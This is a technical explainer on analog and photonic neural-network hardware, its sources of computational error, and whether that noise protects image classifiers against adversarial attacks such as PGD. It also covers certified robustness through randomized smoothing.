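# Hardware noise in analog and photonic neural networks as a defence against adversarial attacks

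## Analog hardware, its errors and adversarial attacks

Analog neural-network hardware does the arithmetic of a neural network with physical quantities, such as electric currents or the strength of light, instead of binary digits. Its main appeal is lower energy use. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying vectors by matrices, and an analog array does this in the same place where it stores the matrix, so the weights (the numbers learned in training) don't have to move between a memory and a processor. However, the arithmetic is inexact, so the same input can give slightly different results from one run to the next, and the results always differ slightly between two chips that hold the same network.

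An adversarial attack changes an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, but enough to change a classifier's answer. Both digital and analog networks are vulnerable. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, simulated analog chips and found that attacks computed for an exact digital copy of a network were often less effective against the analog version. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, reported added robustness on a physical chip. Results like these leave open whether the network became harder to fool or the attacker merely had wrong information about it, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on the effect.

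### How a crossbar multiplies

A crossbar is a grid of row and column wires with a programmable resistive device at every crossing. The conductance of a device (how readily it passes current, the inverse of its resistance) stands for one weight. To multiply, the chip puts the input vector on the rows as voltages. By Ohm's law, the device where row i meets column j passes a current V_i G_ij. All the devices of a column feed one wire, and by Kirchhoff's law their currents add up:

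I_j = Σ_i V_i G_ij

That sum is one entry of the vector–matrix product, and every column delivers its entry at the same moment.

Take two rows and two columns. The devices of column 1 have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens (µS), those of column 2 have 20 and 8, and the two row voltages are 0.2 V and 0.1 V. Then

I_1 = 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.0 µA

I_2 = 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.8 µA

If the column currents are the scores of two classes, class 1 wins. But if the 30 µS device is actually at 27 µS, 10% too low, I_1 becomes 2.0 + 2.7 = 4.7 µA and class 2 wins. The current is only 6% too low because the other device in the column is exact. The error equals the second row voltage times the missing 3 µS, so it varies with the input and is zero when that voltage is zero.

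A conductance cannot be negative, so real chips use at least two devices for each weight and subtract one current from the other. Designers split large matrices into tiles that fit the array. If a device can hold only a few distinct levels, they spread one weight over several devices. Digital-to-analog converters turn the inputs into voltages or pulses, and analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) turn the column currents back into numbers.

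### Where the errors come from

In phase-change memory, a common device type, the conductance depends on how much of a small volume of material is crystalline and how much is glassy. Electrical pulses change this balance, but they never set the conductance exactly to its target. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (Rasch, Mackin and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of this programming error based on measurements of such devices. The error follows a bell curve whose standard deviation ranges from about 0.26 µS when the target conductance is zero to about 1.06 µS when it is at its maximum. The error remains until the device is reprogrammed.

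The conductance then falls as the material relaxes. In the same model, a device keeps a fraction ((t + t0)/t0)^(−ν) of its conductance at time t after programming, where t0 is 20 seconds and the average exponent ν lies between 0.049 and 0.1, depending on the target. With ν = 0.05, about 77% of the conductance remains after an hour and 49% after a year. An operator can easily correct the average loss by running known test inputs, comparing the outputs with those from the first day and rescaling. But ν differs from device to device, so rescaling by a single factor leaves a slowly changing pattern of weight errors.

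Reading a device introduces two kinds of noise. Its conductance fluctuates, most strongly at low frequencies (1/f noise), and it jumps between discrete levels (random telegraph noise). Rasch and colleagues split this read noise by speed, drawing the slow part once before a test and holding it for the whole test set, while redrawing the fast part at every multiplication. The same physical process can therefore look like a fixed error to an attacker who finishes in a minute and a changing one to an attacker who returns a month later. Amplifiers and other circuits at the end of each column also add fresh noise, whose size does not depend on the input.

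Wire resistance lowers the voltage that reaches the far devices when current flows along a wire, an effect that engineers call IR drop. The same input and weights always produce the same drop, but it depends on all the inputs and weights of the array at once. Roy and colleagues had to train a small neural network on circuit simulations to predict the distorted currents. How much this matters varies with the design. In the simulations in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026), the error from wire resistance was about 4% of the typical output in the worst layer, while one step of a 4-bit ADC was about half the typical output. Lammie and colleagues treat the effect as part of the random output noise because they consider it small, while Rasch and colleagues compute it from the input. This choice matters for robustness because an attacker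 can average out random noise but has to learn an error that depends on the input.

Temperature and supply voltage also move the results, as *Noisy Machines* (2020) notes, alongside variation in manufacturing. Sorted by behaviour over time, the main errors are these:

| Source of error | Over time | Dependence on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Programming error | Fixed until the next rewrite | Scales with the voltage on the device |
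| Wire resistance | Fixed for a given input and set of weights | Depends on all inputs together |
| Rounding and clipping in converters | Fixed for a given input | Depends on the value at the converter |
| Read noise, slow part | Nearly fixed within one test | Scales with the voltage on the device |
| Read noise, fast part | Fresh at every multiplication | Grows with the inputs |
| Amplifier noise at the output | Fresh at every multiplication | None |
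| Drift | Slow change | Scales with the voltage on the device |
| Temperature, supply voltage | Slow change | Differs from circuit to circuit |

For many purposes two error terms are enough. Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, write the analog product of an input x and a weight matrix W as

y = x(W + ε_W) + ε_Y

The error model draws the weight error ε_W once for each deployment and a new output error ε_Y at every multiplication. It was checked against measurements from 100 flash-memory chips.

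These hardware errors reduce accuracy even without an attack. In simulations by Rasch and colleagues, the combined error was about 15% of the length of the correct output vector, roughly what rounding to 4 bits would cause. When they ran ResNet-32, a standard image classifier, on the simulated hardware without retraining it, its error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, rose from 5.80% to 11.68% after an hour of drift and to 15.21% after a year. Hardware-aware training recovers most of this kind of loss by simulating the errors during training so that the network learns to tolerate them. Across eleven networks, it reduced the worst drop in accuracy from 21.81 percentage points to 2.65. Noise on the inputs and outputs of the arrays reduced accuracy more than noise on the weights.

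Researchers disagree about whether a network must be trained separately for each analog chip. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, hold that nobody can simply copy weights from one analog chip to another, and that a model needs training, or at least fine-tuning, on the system that will run it. Rasch and colleagues consider this too slow and costly for wide use. They train once per chip family with generic noise, and five of their eleven networks came within 1% of the digital reference. Their evidence is simulated, but it suggests that a network can keep its accuracy on many chips without being fitted to each one. Each chip still computes a slightly different function, so what an attacker learns from one does not fully apply to another.

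### Multiplying with light

Optical networks replace the voltages with light. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Mach–Zehnder interferometer as the building block of the mainstream design. A splitter divides a beam between two paths, a small heater delays the light in one of them, and a second splitter recombines the paths. The waves reinforce or cancel each other depending on the delay, so a phase difference φ sends a share cos²(φ/2) of the power to one exit and sin²(φ/2) to the other. A mesh of interferometers multiplies a vector of light amplitudes by a matrix determined by the heater settings. Other designs use microrings, tiny loops that each weaken one wavelength by an adjustable amount.

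Photonic networks have the same classes of error as crossbars. Splitters that do not divide the light exactly in half cause a fixed error. In the simulations of *Asymptotically Fault-Tolerant Programmable Photonics* (2021), deviations of 1–2% noticeably lowered a network's accuracy, and the loss grew with the size of the mesh. Heat also leaks from one phase shifter to its neighbours. This error stays constant while the settings do, and much of it can be measured and corrected. In *Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training* (2022), a correction cut the spread of one phase, programmed to 0.5π, from 0.015π to 0.003π. Noise that varies from one run to the next comes from the laser and from the random arrival of photons at the detector (shot noise). Shot noise grows with the square root of the light power, so it depends on the input. Temperature changes cause slow drift,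 especially in microrings. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) puts the usual limit on effective precision at 4 to 8 bits.

### Where the chips stand

Analog inference hardware in 2026 consists largely of prototypes, though the electronic ones have grown quickly. Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *3D-NAND-CIM*, describe a chip from IBM and Micron that computes inside the dense flash memory otherwise used for storage. It has room for 24 million weights. With all 11 million weights of an image classifier on the chip, and the operations other than matrix multiplication in software, it classified 95.96% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 96.39% for the same network entirely in software. On CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes, the gap was wider: 76.57% against 79.8%. The standard deviation of the multiplication error was 4.1% of the largest output. (This figure is not comparable with the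 15% of Rasch and colleagues, who divide by the length of the whole output vector.)

That is a precision of between 3 and 4 bits. *Analogue in-memory computing coming of age*, written by the designers of IBM's 64-core phase-change chip of 2023, reports that the chip had already reached this range, with 92.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Density has since risen from about 28,000 weights per square millimetre on that chip to 4.8 million on the newer one. Hardware error has therefore persisted as the chips have grown, but a well-prepared network can lose less than half a percentage point of accuracy to it on an easy task.

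Photonic processors are smaller. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) reviews the two large ones of 2025: a package with four optical cores of 128 × 128 elements, which reached 86.4% on CIFAR-10, and a 64 × 64 accelerator with more than 16,000 optical components. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* still places optical computing for frontier language models at the research stage, mainly because converting between light and electronics cancels the savings and few parameters fit on a chip. In its own announcement, the British company Lumai (2026) claims that its server runs language models of 8 and 70 billion parameters in real time with a hybrid of optical and digital processing.

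### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Roy and colleagues write F(θ, x) for the class that a network with parameters θ assigns to an image x. The attacker looks for a small change δ such that F(θ, x + δ) differs from F(θ, x). Most experiments set a budget ε, which is the most that any pixel may change. With the usual 256 brightness levels, a budget of 8/255 lets each pixel get brighter or darker by up to eight levels.

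Small input changes can be enough to change the answer of the crossbar with the exact conductances, where class 1 led by 0.2 µA. Raising the first voltage by an amount d and lowering the second by the same amount shrinks the lead by (10 + 22) × d, because the two columns differ by 10 µS in the first row and by 22 µS in the second. The answer changes if d exceeds 6.25 millivolts. A random disturbance of that size would usually have less effect, since its effects on the two rows would often cancel. An attacker can do more by changing every input in its most harmful direction, and an image has thousands of inputs.

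Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds those directions by calculus. Let L be the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on image x with true label y. From the current version x(t) of the image, PGD computes

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y) ) )

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step α. The projection Π then returns any pixel outside the budget ε or the valid range from 0 to 1 to the nearest allowed value. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that starts at 0.500 and always gets the same sign reaches its limit of about 0.531 after four steps, and the projection cancels the fifth. Roy and colleagues ran 30 such steps per image.

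Because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components, even large errors in their size don't weaken the attack as long as the signs are right. When the signs are wrong, PGD steps in the wrong direction and can miss an adversarial example that lies close by. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can make a vulnerable network look robust.

Square Attack, a random search, is a common check on this because it uses no gradients. The attacker changes random square patches of the image within the perturbation budget, submits the result to the network and reads the output scores. The attacker keeps the change if it raises the loss and otherwise discards it, then tries another. The search ends when the network misclassifies the image or the attacker runs out of queries. Roy and colleagues set the limit at 1,000 queries on digital hardware.

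### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker does not have the weights and can only submit inputs and read outputs, which is enough to run Square Attack. A black-box attacker can also train substitutes for the network. In the version Roy and colleagues tested, the attacker records a network's output scores on many images, trains three other networks to reproduce them and runs PGD on those three. This is a transfer attack, one computed on one model and used against another. It works to the extent that different networks make the same mistakes.

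Analog hardware blurs the distinction between white-box and transfer attacks. In the white-box attack of Roy and colleagues, the attacker knows every weight but assumes that the multiplications are digital and exact, so the gradients are right for the software but slightly wrong for the chip. The attack is therefore white-box with regard to the weights and a transfer attack with regard to the function that the hardware computes. If it fails, the cause may be the attacker's ignorance of the hardware more than the robustness of the network.

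An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Against an analog chip, this is usually a hardware-in-the-loop attack, in which the attacker runs trial inputs on the chip or a simulation of it. Inference chips do not compute gradients, so Roy and colleagues took each layer's activations from the simulated analog hardware and calculated the derivatives as if the multiplications had been exact. Such an attack can still be less effective if, for example, the attacker's crossbar differs from the target's in size or resistance.

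### Measuring success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and adversarial accuracy is the same share after an attack. Attack success rate, which Lammie and colleagues use, is the share of images classified correctly before the attack that the network misclassifies after it.

Suppose a digital network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and 300 of those are still correct after an attack, while the other 100 images stay wrong. Clean accuracy is 90%, adversarial accuracy is 30%, and the attack success rate is 600/900, or about 67%. If the same network runs on a noisy chip that classifies only 750 clean images correctly, and 300 of those are still correct after the attack, adversarial accuracy is still 30%, but the success rate drops to 450/750, or 60%. The chip looks more robust by that measure, although it classifies no more attacked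 images correctly than the digital network did. The success rate fell because the chip had already misclassified more images before the attack, and noise tends to affect images near the border between classes, which an attack would have flipped most easily.

Lammie and colleagues argue that the success rate is sufficiently independent of clean accuracy, except where clean accuracy falls below 25%. They tested this by tracking both numbers while a digital network trained. That test did not cover accuracy that a finished network loses to hardware noise, so in that case it is safer to look at all three figures. These figures also vary randomly because the noise changes on each run. An image near a decision boundary can be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, even without an attack, so Rasch and colleagues averaged their error rates over 24 repeats.

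## How hardware errors can make an attack fail

An attack on an analog chip can fail in four ways. The attacker's gradients may come from a function slightly different from the one the chip computes, or they may be too noisy to follow. The altered image may be so close to the decision boundary that a small hardware error moves it back across. Or the noise may have made the network's answer stable around the image, so that no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget. The network itself is harder to fool only in this last case. In the other three, a better-informed or more patient attacker succeeds.

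### Gradients of the wrong function

A linear model can illustrate the effect of gradient mismatch alone. The model has 100 inputs x_i, each with a weight w_i of +1 or −1, and it answers "class A" when its score, Σ w_i x_i, is positive. An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.01 lowers the score most by moving every input 0.01 against the sign of its weight, which reduces the score by 0.01 × Σ|w_i| = 1.00.

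Now suppose a chip stores w_i + e_i instead of w_i, where the errors e_i are independent and average zero. The attacker knows only the exact weights and makes the same change as before. On the chip, the score falls by

0.01 × Σ sign(w_i)(w_i + e_i) = 1.00 + 0.01 × Σ sign(w_i) e_i

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the last term has a standard deviation of 0.01 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.01, so the attack shifts the score by 1.00, give or take 0.01. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, they are as large as the weights, and about 16% of the weights have the wrong sign on the chip. The attack still shifts the score by 1.00 on average, give or take 0.10.

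An attacker who knows the errors can do better by moving each input against the sign of w_i + e_i. This lowers the score by 0.01 × Σ|w_i + e_i|, or about 1.17 on average. The transfer attack, which is made without knowing the errors, lowers it by about 0.17 less, but that difference comes from vulnerability the errors created. The transfer attack still lowers the score by as much, on average, as it does on the exact model.

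The errors change the clean score far more than they change the attack's effect. With inputs of about 0.5, errors of standard deviation 0.1 move the clean score by about 0.5, which is fifty times their effect on the attack. Errors of standard deviation 1 move it by about 5, so the classifier would become unusable long before the errors weakened the attack much. Errors that don't average zero don't necessarily help either. If drift reduces every conductance to 77% of its value, the attack shifts the score by only 0.77, but the clean score shrinks by the same factor, so the same images change class.

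Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treat the loss as approximately linear near the image. They find that the success of a transfer attack depends on how large the target's gradients are, how well they align with the gradients the attacker used, and how irregular the attacked loss is. In the example with errors of standard deviation 1, the exact and analog gradients point about 45 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.71, but the errors also lengthen the gradient from 10 to about 14.1. The effect of a change of fixed total length along the exact gradient is proportional to the analog gradient's length times the cosine. That product is about 10, the same as without errors. A low similarity between digital and analog gradients is therefore not enough to show that a transfer attack will fail.

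Nonlinear layers can amplify the effect of hardware errors on the gradient. The ReLU, a common unit in neural networks, passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. An error in an early layer can switch a ReLU on or off, which adds whole terms to the gradient or removes them, and the differences build up through the layers. An attack like PGD also searches for inputs where the exact network's loss is especially high. If the loss has a narrow peak at such an input, hardware errors that shift the peak in any direction lower the loss there.

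Suppose that the loss along one direction has a bell-shaped peak of height 1 and width b, and that the chip's errors shift it sideways by a random distance with standard deviation c. At the old summit, the average loss on the chip is

b / √(b² + c²)

This is 0.71 if the typical shift equals the width of the peak and 0.32 if it is three times as large. A linear model has a uniform slope and no peaks, so the gains and losses cancel. Demontis and colleagues describe the same problem for attacks computed on complex models. Such an attack can settle in a local optimum that fails even against the same kind of classifier trained on different data. Simpler models with smoother losses are usually better substitutes for the target. An attacker who doesn't know the target chip can get a similarly smooth loss by averaging over many simulated chips with different random errors, which flattens the narrow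 peaks.

Gradient mismatch can therefore reduce the success of a transfer attack, but it does not make adversarial examples for the chip rarer, and they may become more common. *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System* (2023) compared networks with and without the device variation of resistive memory. The networks with variation were trained to compensate for it and matched the others on clean images, but their resistance to adversarial examples was lower by 1.08% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and by 18.78% on CIFAR-10. The compensating training may account for part of that loss, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fixed error protects a network in general.

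### Gradients buried in noise

An attacker who can run trial inputs on the chip no longer has to guess its fixed errors. The remaining obstacle is fresh noise, which disturbs every measurement. If one component of the gradient has a true value of 1 and each run adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3, a single run gives the attacker the correct sign with probability Φ(1/3) ≈ 63%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

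Averaging n runs divides the error's standard deviation by √n. After 100 runs it is 0.3, and the sign is right with probability Φ(3.33), which is over 99.9%. If each input moves the right way with probability q, the attack shifts the linear model's score by (2q − 1) × 1.00 on average. The average shift is 0.26 with one run per gradient, 0.71 with ten runs and almost the full 1.00 with a hundred.

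An attack with many steps does some of this averaging without any change to its design, so noise that would severely weaken a one-step attack has much less effect on it. PGD with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255 would move each pixel in the right direction 63% of the time and in the wrong direction otherwise, with projection stopping the pixel at either limit of the budget. In the linear model, the pixels drift towards the correct limit, and their average displacement settles at about two thirds of the budget.

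Attacks that don't use gradients face the same problem. Square Attack, for example, has to compare two noisy readings to tell whether the loss has risen. If the true rise is a third of the noise in each reading, the comparison is right 59% of the time. Averaging 100 readings on each side raises this to 99%, but each comparison then takes 200 queries. Under the limit of 1,000 queries that Roy and colleagues set, the attacker could make only about five comparisons. The combination of noise and an enforced query limit can therefore protect a chip.

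An attacker can average over a defence's randomness, a method called expectation over transformation. In *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) averaged 80 runs at every step when they attacked networks with deliberately added noise. They concede that much larger averages would weaken their results. Whether 80 runs are enough depends on how large the noise is relative to the signal. Averaging 80 runs gives the right sign for 99.9% of gradient components if the noise is three times the size of the component, but for only 62% if it is thirty times. A tester should therefore keep raising the number of runs until adversarial accuracy stops falling.

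Averaging converges on the gradient of the function this particular chip computes, including its fixed errors. That is the right gradient for attacking the chip, so the attacker doesn't want to remove those errors.

### Images left just past the boundary

Some attacks that change the image in the right direction succeed on the digital network but fail on the chip because they stop too close to the decision boundary. Suppose an altered image has crossed the boundary by a margin of 0.1 in the score, and the hardware adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chip then classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(−0.1/0.5) = 42%. With a margin of 1.5, the probability is Φ(−3), or about 0.1%.

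Many attacks search for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer, so the changed image ends up barely across the decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues contrast these with attacks that use the whole allowed change to make the network as confident as possible in the wrong answer. The second kind changes the image more and transfers better to other networks.

The experiments of Pinot and colleagues fit this explanation, because a little noise helped much more against attacks that look for a small change than against PGD, which keeps pushing the image further within a fixed budget. They added noise to CIFAR-10 images during both training and testing, at first with a standard deviation of only 0.01 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 95.8% to 95.4%. Adversarial accuracy rose from 3.4% to 29.4% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and from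 3.5% to 19.3% under ElasticNet, a similar attack. Under PGD it rose only from 38.4% to 40.8%, though this PGD attack was weak even against the unprotected network.

Fixed error can also move an image back across the boundary, but a given chip then returns the same answer every time, so the attack always fails on 42% of chips and always succeeds on the rest. If the noise changes on every run, the attacker can submit the image again. When each attempt fails 42% of the time, three attempts all fail only 7% of the time. The chip's owner can't fix this by running each image many times and taking the most common answer, because 58% of the runs give the wrong class, which therefore usually wins the vote.

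### Smoothing with random noise

Voting helps when the boundary is irregular. Suppose that an adversarial example lies in a small pocket of the wrong class close to an ordinary image. If random noise scatters the image over a region much larger than the pocket, most of the noisy copies miss it, and they still miss it when the attacker moves the starting point inside. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this idea into a guarantee. From any classifier f they construct a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise disturbs the input:

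g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Every pixel gets independent noise with the same standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that f assigns class A to a noisy copy of x, and suppose that p is more than one half. Then g returns class A for every altered image x + δ as long as the length of the change stays below the radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and length means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

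In the proof, the worst case among all classifiers that give class A with probability p around x is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The shift lowers its probability of class A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p keeps at least this probability. With several classes, an upper limit on the probability p_B of the runner-up gives the more general radius σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, and that smoothing a linear two-class model leaves its answers unchanged, so the benefit of smoothing comes entirely from averaging out irregularities.

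With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 1.5/255. The usual budget of 8/255 per value allows changes of length up to 1.74, well beyond what this guarantee covers.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by votes. They run 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner, then another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. The number of votes also limits the radius. Even if all n votes agree, the lower limit for p is 0.001^(1/n), which allows a radius of 1.5σ after 100 votes and 3.8σ after 100,000.

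On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, their smoothed network was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the images. Its accuracy on unattacked images was 67%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics processor, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for 50,000 images at more than 1,500 processor-hours. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) argues that far fewer votes are enough if a slightly smaller radius is acceptable. Prediction without a certificate was much faster, taking 0.15 seconds per image with 100 votes, but the procedure gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close.

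Smoothing only works if f classifies noisy images well, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) found that smoothing was ineffective without such training, and that the training alone gave some robustness. Some of the robustness of an analog network that has gone through hardware-aware training may therefore come from its weights rather than from hardware noise, and that part would be the same on a digital processor.

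An analog chip that runs each image once takes no vote, so it does not compute g, but the same proof still limits how far an attack can lower its chance of being correct. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, a single run is still correct with probability at least Φ(1.28 − 0.64) = 74% after a change of length 0.16. Pinot and colleagues also bound the accuracy that any attack can take away in this single-run case, but their bound is loose. If the network gives one class 90% of the time and another 10% of the time on every image, the bound allows a loss of 28 percentage points even from an attack of size zero.

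### Noise after the first layer

Hardware noise arises inside the network, not on the image. The guarantee can be extended to the simplest case, in which the first layer multiplies the image x by a matrix W without error and the chip adds Gaussian noise η to the result before the remaining layers h process it. The network then computes h(Wx + η).

Apply the theorem to h, with z = Wx in place of the image. The answer stays the same for every shift of z shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). A change δ in the image shifts z by Wδ, whose length is at most ‖W‖ × ‖δ‖, where the spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. The guaranteed radius on the image is therefore

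R = σ Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖W‖

With σ = 0.25, p = 0.9 and a norm of 2, this gives 0.32/2 = 0.16. The theorem allows f, and hence h, to be random, so the later layers can have any hardware errors that are independent of the noise in the first layer. The theorem also holds if the first layer has a fixed programming error, provided that ‖W‖ is the norm of the matrix actually stored on the chip.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, had already put noise inside networks for this purpose. Their method, PixelDP, is based on differential privacy, which adds noise to database queries so that no single record can change the answers much. PixelDP treats pixels as the records. The proof is different and gives smaller radii, but the noise it needs also grows with the largest factor by which the layers before the noise can magnify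 a change. For a linear first layer, that factor is again the spectral norm. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, PixelDP certified 60% accuracy against changes of length up to 0.1, while clean accuracy fell by roughly nine percentage points.

Their work also identifies some conditions that matter for hardware. No connection may bypass the noisy layer, because an attacker could use it to send a change around the noise. Placing the noise deeper in the network weakens the guarantee, since the factors by which the preceding layers can amplify a change multiply. Training has to limit those factors. Otherwise it enlarges the weights before the noise until the noise is negligible next to the signal, which voids the guarantee. Designers of analog chips deliberately do much the same when they use the full range of conductances and voltages to get a cleaner signal. The radius depends on the ratio σ/‖W‖, so every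 such improvement shrinks the radius.

In the simulations of Rasch and colleagues, the combined hardware error is about 15% of the output's length, which allows a rough estimate of how much protection a chip's noise could guarantee. If all of this error were fresh Gaussian noise, which is a generous assumption, and were spread over m outputs, it would have σ = 0.15‖Wx‖/√m. Since ‖Wx‖ is at most ‖W‖ × ‖x‖, the certified radius can be no larger than 0.15 × ‖x‖ × Φ⁻¹(p)/√m, where p is the share of runs that agree. A CIFAR-10 image of medium brightness has a length of about 28, and a first layer with 16 channels of 32 × 32 outputs has m = 16,384. For p = 0.9, the radius is then at most 0.04, or about a fifth of one brightness level per pixel. Even for p = 0.999, it is only about half a level, while attackers are usually allowed eight. The network may be more robust than its certificate shows,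 but this guarantee would not explain why a chip withstands attacks of 8/255.

### Errors that the proof does not cover

Fixed errors do not justify any certified radius. A chip with only fixed errors computes one deterministic function, which can have an adversarial example right next to any image. The voting procedure would not detect this, because all 100,000 votes would be the same. Someone who had measured σ from the differences between chips would then wrongly certify a radius of 3.8σ. In the theorem, σ describes noise that changes from one vote to the next, and this chip has none. Slow read noise causes a milder version of the same mistake, because it barely changes during a test and makes the votes agree too often.

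Rounding is a problem only if it happens before the noise. If the converter at the chip's input has few levels, it can turn a tiny change in a pixel into a jump of a whole level, so the spectral norm no longer limits how far the attacker can shift the result. Rounding by the output converters is harmless because it comes after the noise.

Fresh noise on the weights fails for another reason. If every weight in a fully connected layer gets an independent error with standard deviation τ at each run, every output gets an error with standard deviation τ‖x‖. The noise therefore depends on the image, and an attacker who changes the image also changes the noise. Cohen and colleagues require σ to be the same everywhere. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows that when σ varies, the worst-case boundary is a sphere instead of a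 flat surface, and the formula for R no longer holds.

Even small differences in the noise level σ matter when inputs have many dimensions. Nearly all Gaussian noise vectors in N dimensions have a length close to σ√N, with a relative spread of about 1/√(2N), or 1.3% for N = 3,072. If σ changes by a few percent, the noise vectors before and after the attack lie in almost separate shells, and a worst-case classifier can distinguish them by length alone. Súkeník and colleagues calculate that for p = 0.9 and CIFAR-10-sized images, no certificate is possible if the noise level at the altered image is below 97.3% of the original. For ImageNet the limit is 99.7%.

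This does not rule out certificates for weight noise. Changing an image of length 28 by 0.16 changes ‖x‖, and with it the noise level, by at most 0.6%, so a fully connected layer with 3,072 outputs would stay within the limit. But the limit is only a minimum requirement, and in practice the two noise levels must be even closer. Convolutional layers are harder to certify because each output depends on only a small patch of the image. Where the patch is almost black, the output has almost no noise, and an attacker can change the noise level by a large factor with a small change in brightness.

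How well the theorem fits the hardware therefore depends on which model of read noise is right. Lammie and colleagues treat the size of read noise as independent of the input, which suits the proof, but in the model of Rasch and colleagues it grows with the inputs. Lammie and colleagues' experiment compares noise on the outputs with noise on the weights.

Certified robustness also depends on the distribution of the noise. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a simple classifier that receives false certificates only because computers round numbers. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), small departures from the assumed randomness can make the certified robustness wrong by a factor of up to 81. Both papers study digital noise, which programmers can specify exactly. Certifying robustness with device noise would require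 measuring its distribution and showing that it stays the same as the chip ages and warms up.

No published work appears to have used a chip's own noise to certify robustness. The closest is a photonic experiment in Klein's *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), which gets its randomness from fluctuations in chaotic light. The network's designer chooses how much each activation should vary, and the hardware translates this into a distribution of light intensity. Klein uses the noise to estimate the uncertainty of the network's answers. Certifying robustness would require the same control over the size of the noise, but the theorem assumes Gaussian noise, and these fluctuations follow Bose–Einstein statistics.

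## Earlier defences based on randomness and how they were tested

A few years before the first claims about noisy chips, several groups added randomness to digital networks to protect them from attacks. These defences had no proofs of robustness, so the evidence for them was that attacks had failed, as it is for analog hardware. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then adapted the attacks to the defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and most of the reported robustness disappeared.

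### Resizing, rounding and pruning

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, randomly changed the size and position of each image before classifying it. They enlarged an image 299 pixels wide to a random width of up to 330 pixels, then padded it with zeros to 331 pixels, which allows 12,528 different versions. The networks needed no retraining. With the defence, the networks still correctly classified at least 97% of the ImageNet images they had classified correctly without it.

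DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack both look for the smallest change to an image that fools the network. They reduced the accuracy of an unprotected Inception-v3 network to 0%. When the attacker knew only the unprotected network, the defended network kept 98.3% accuracy under DeepFool and 96.9% under Carlini–Wagner, but a single gradient step of 10/255 reduced it to 52.4%. The smallest-change attacks had probably stopped just past the decision boundary, where a slight shift of the image was enough to undo them. In the hardest test, the attacker knew about the defence and looked for changes that fooled 21 chosen versions of an image at once. Accuracy then fell to 62.9% under Carlini–Wagner and 32.8% under the single large step.

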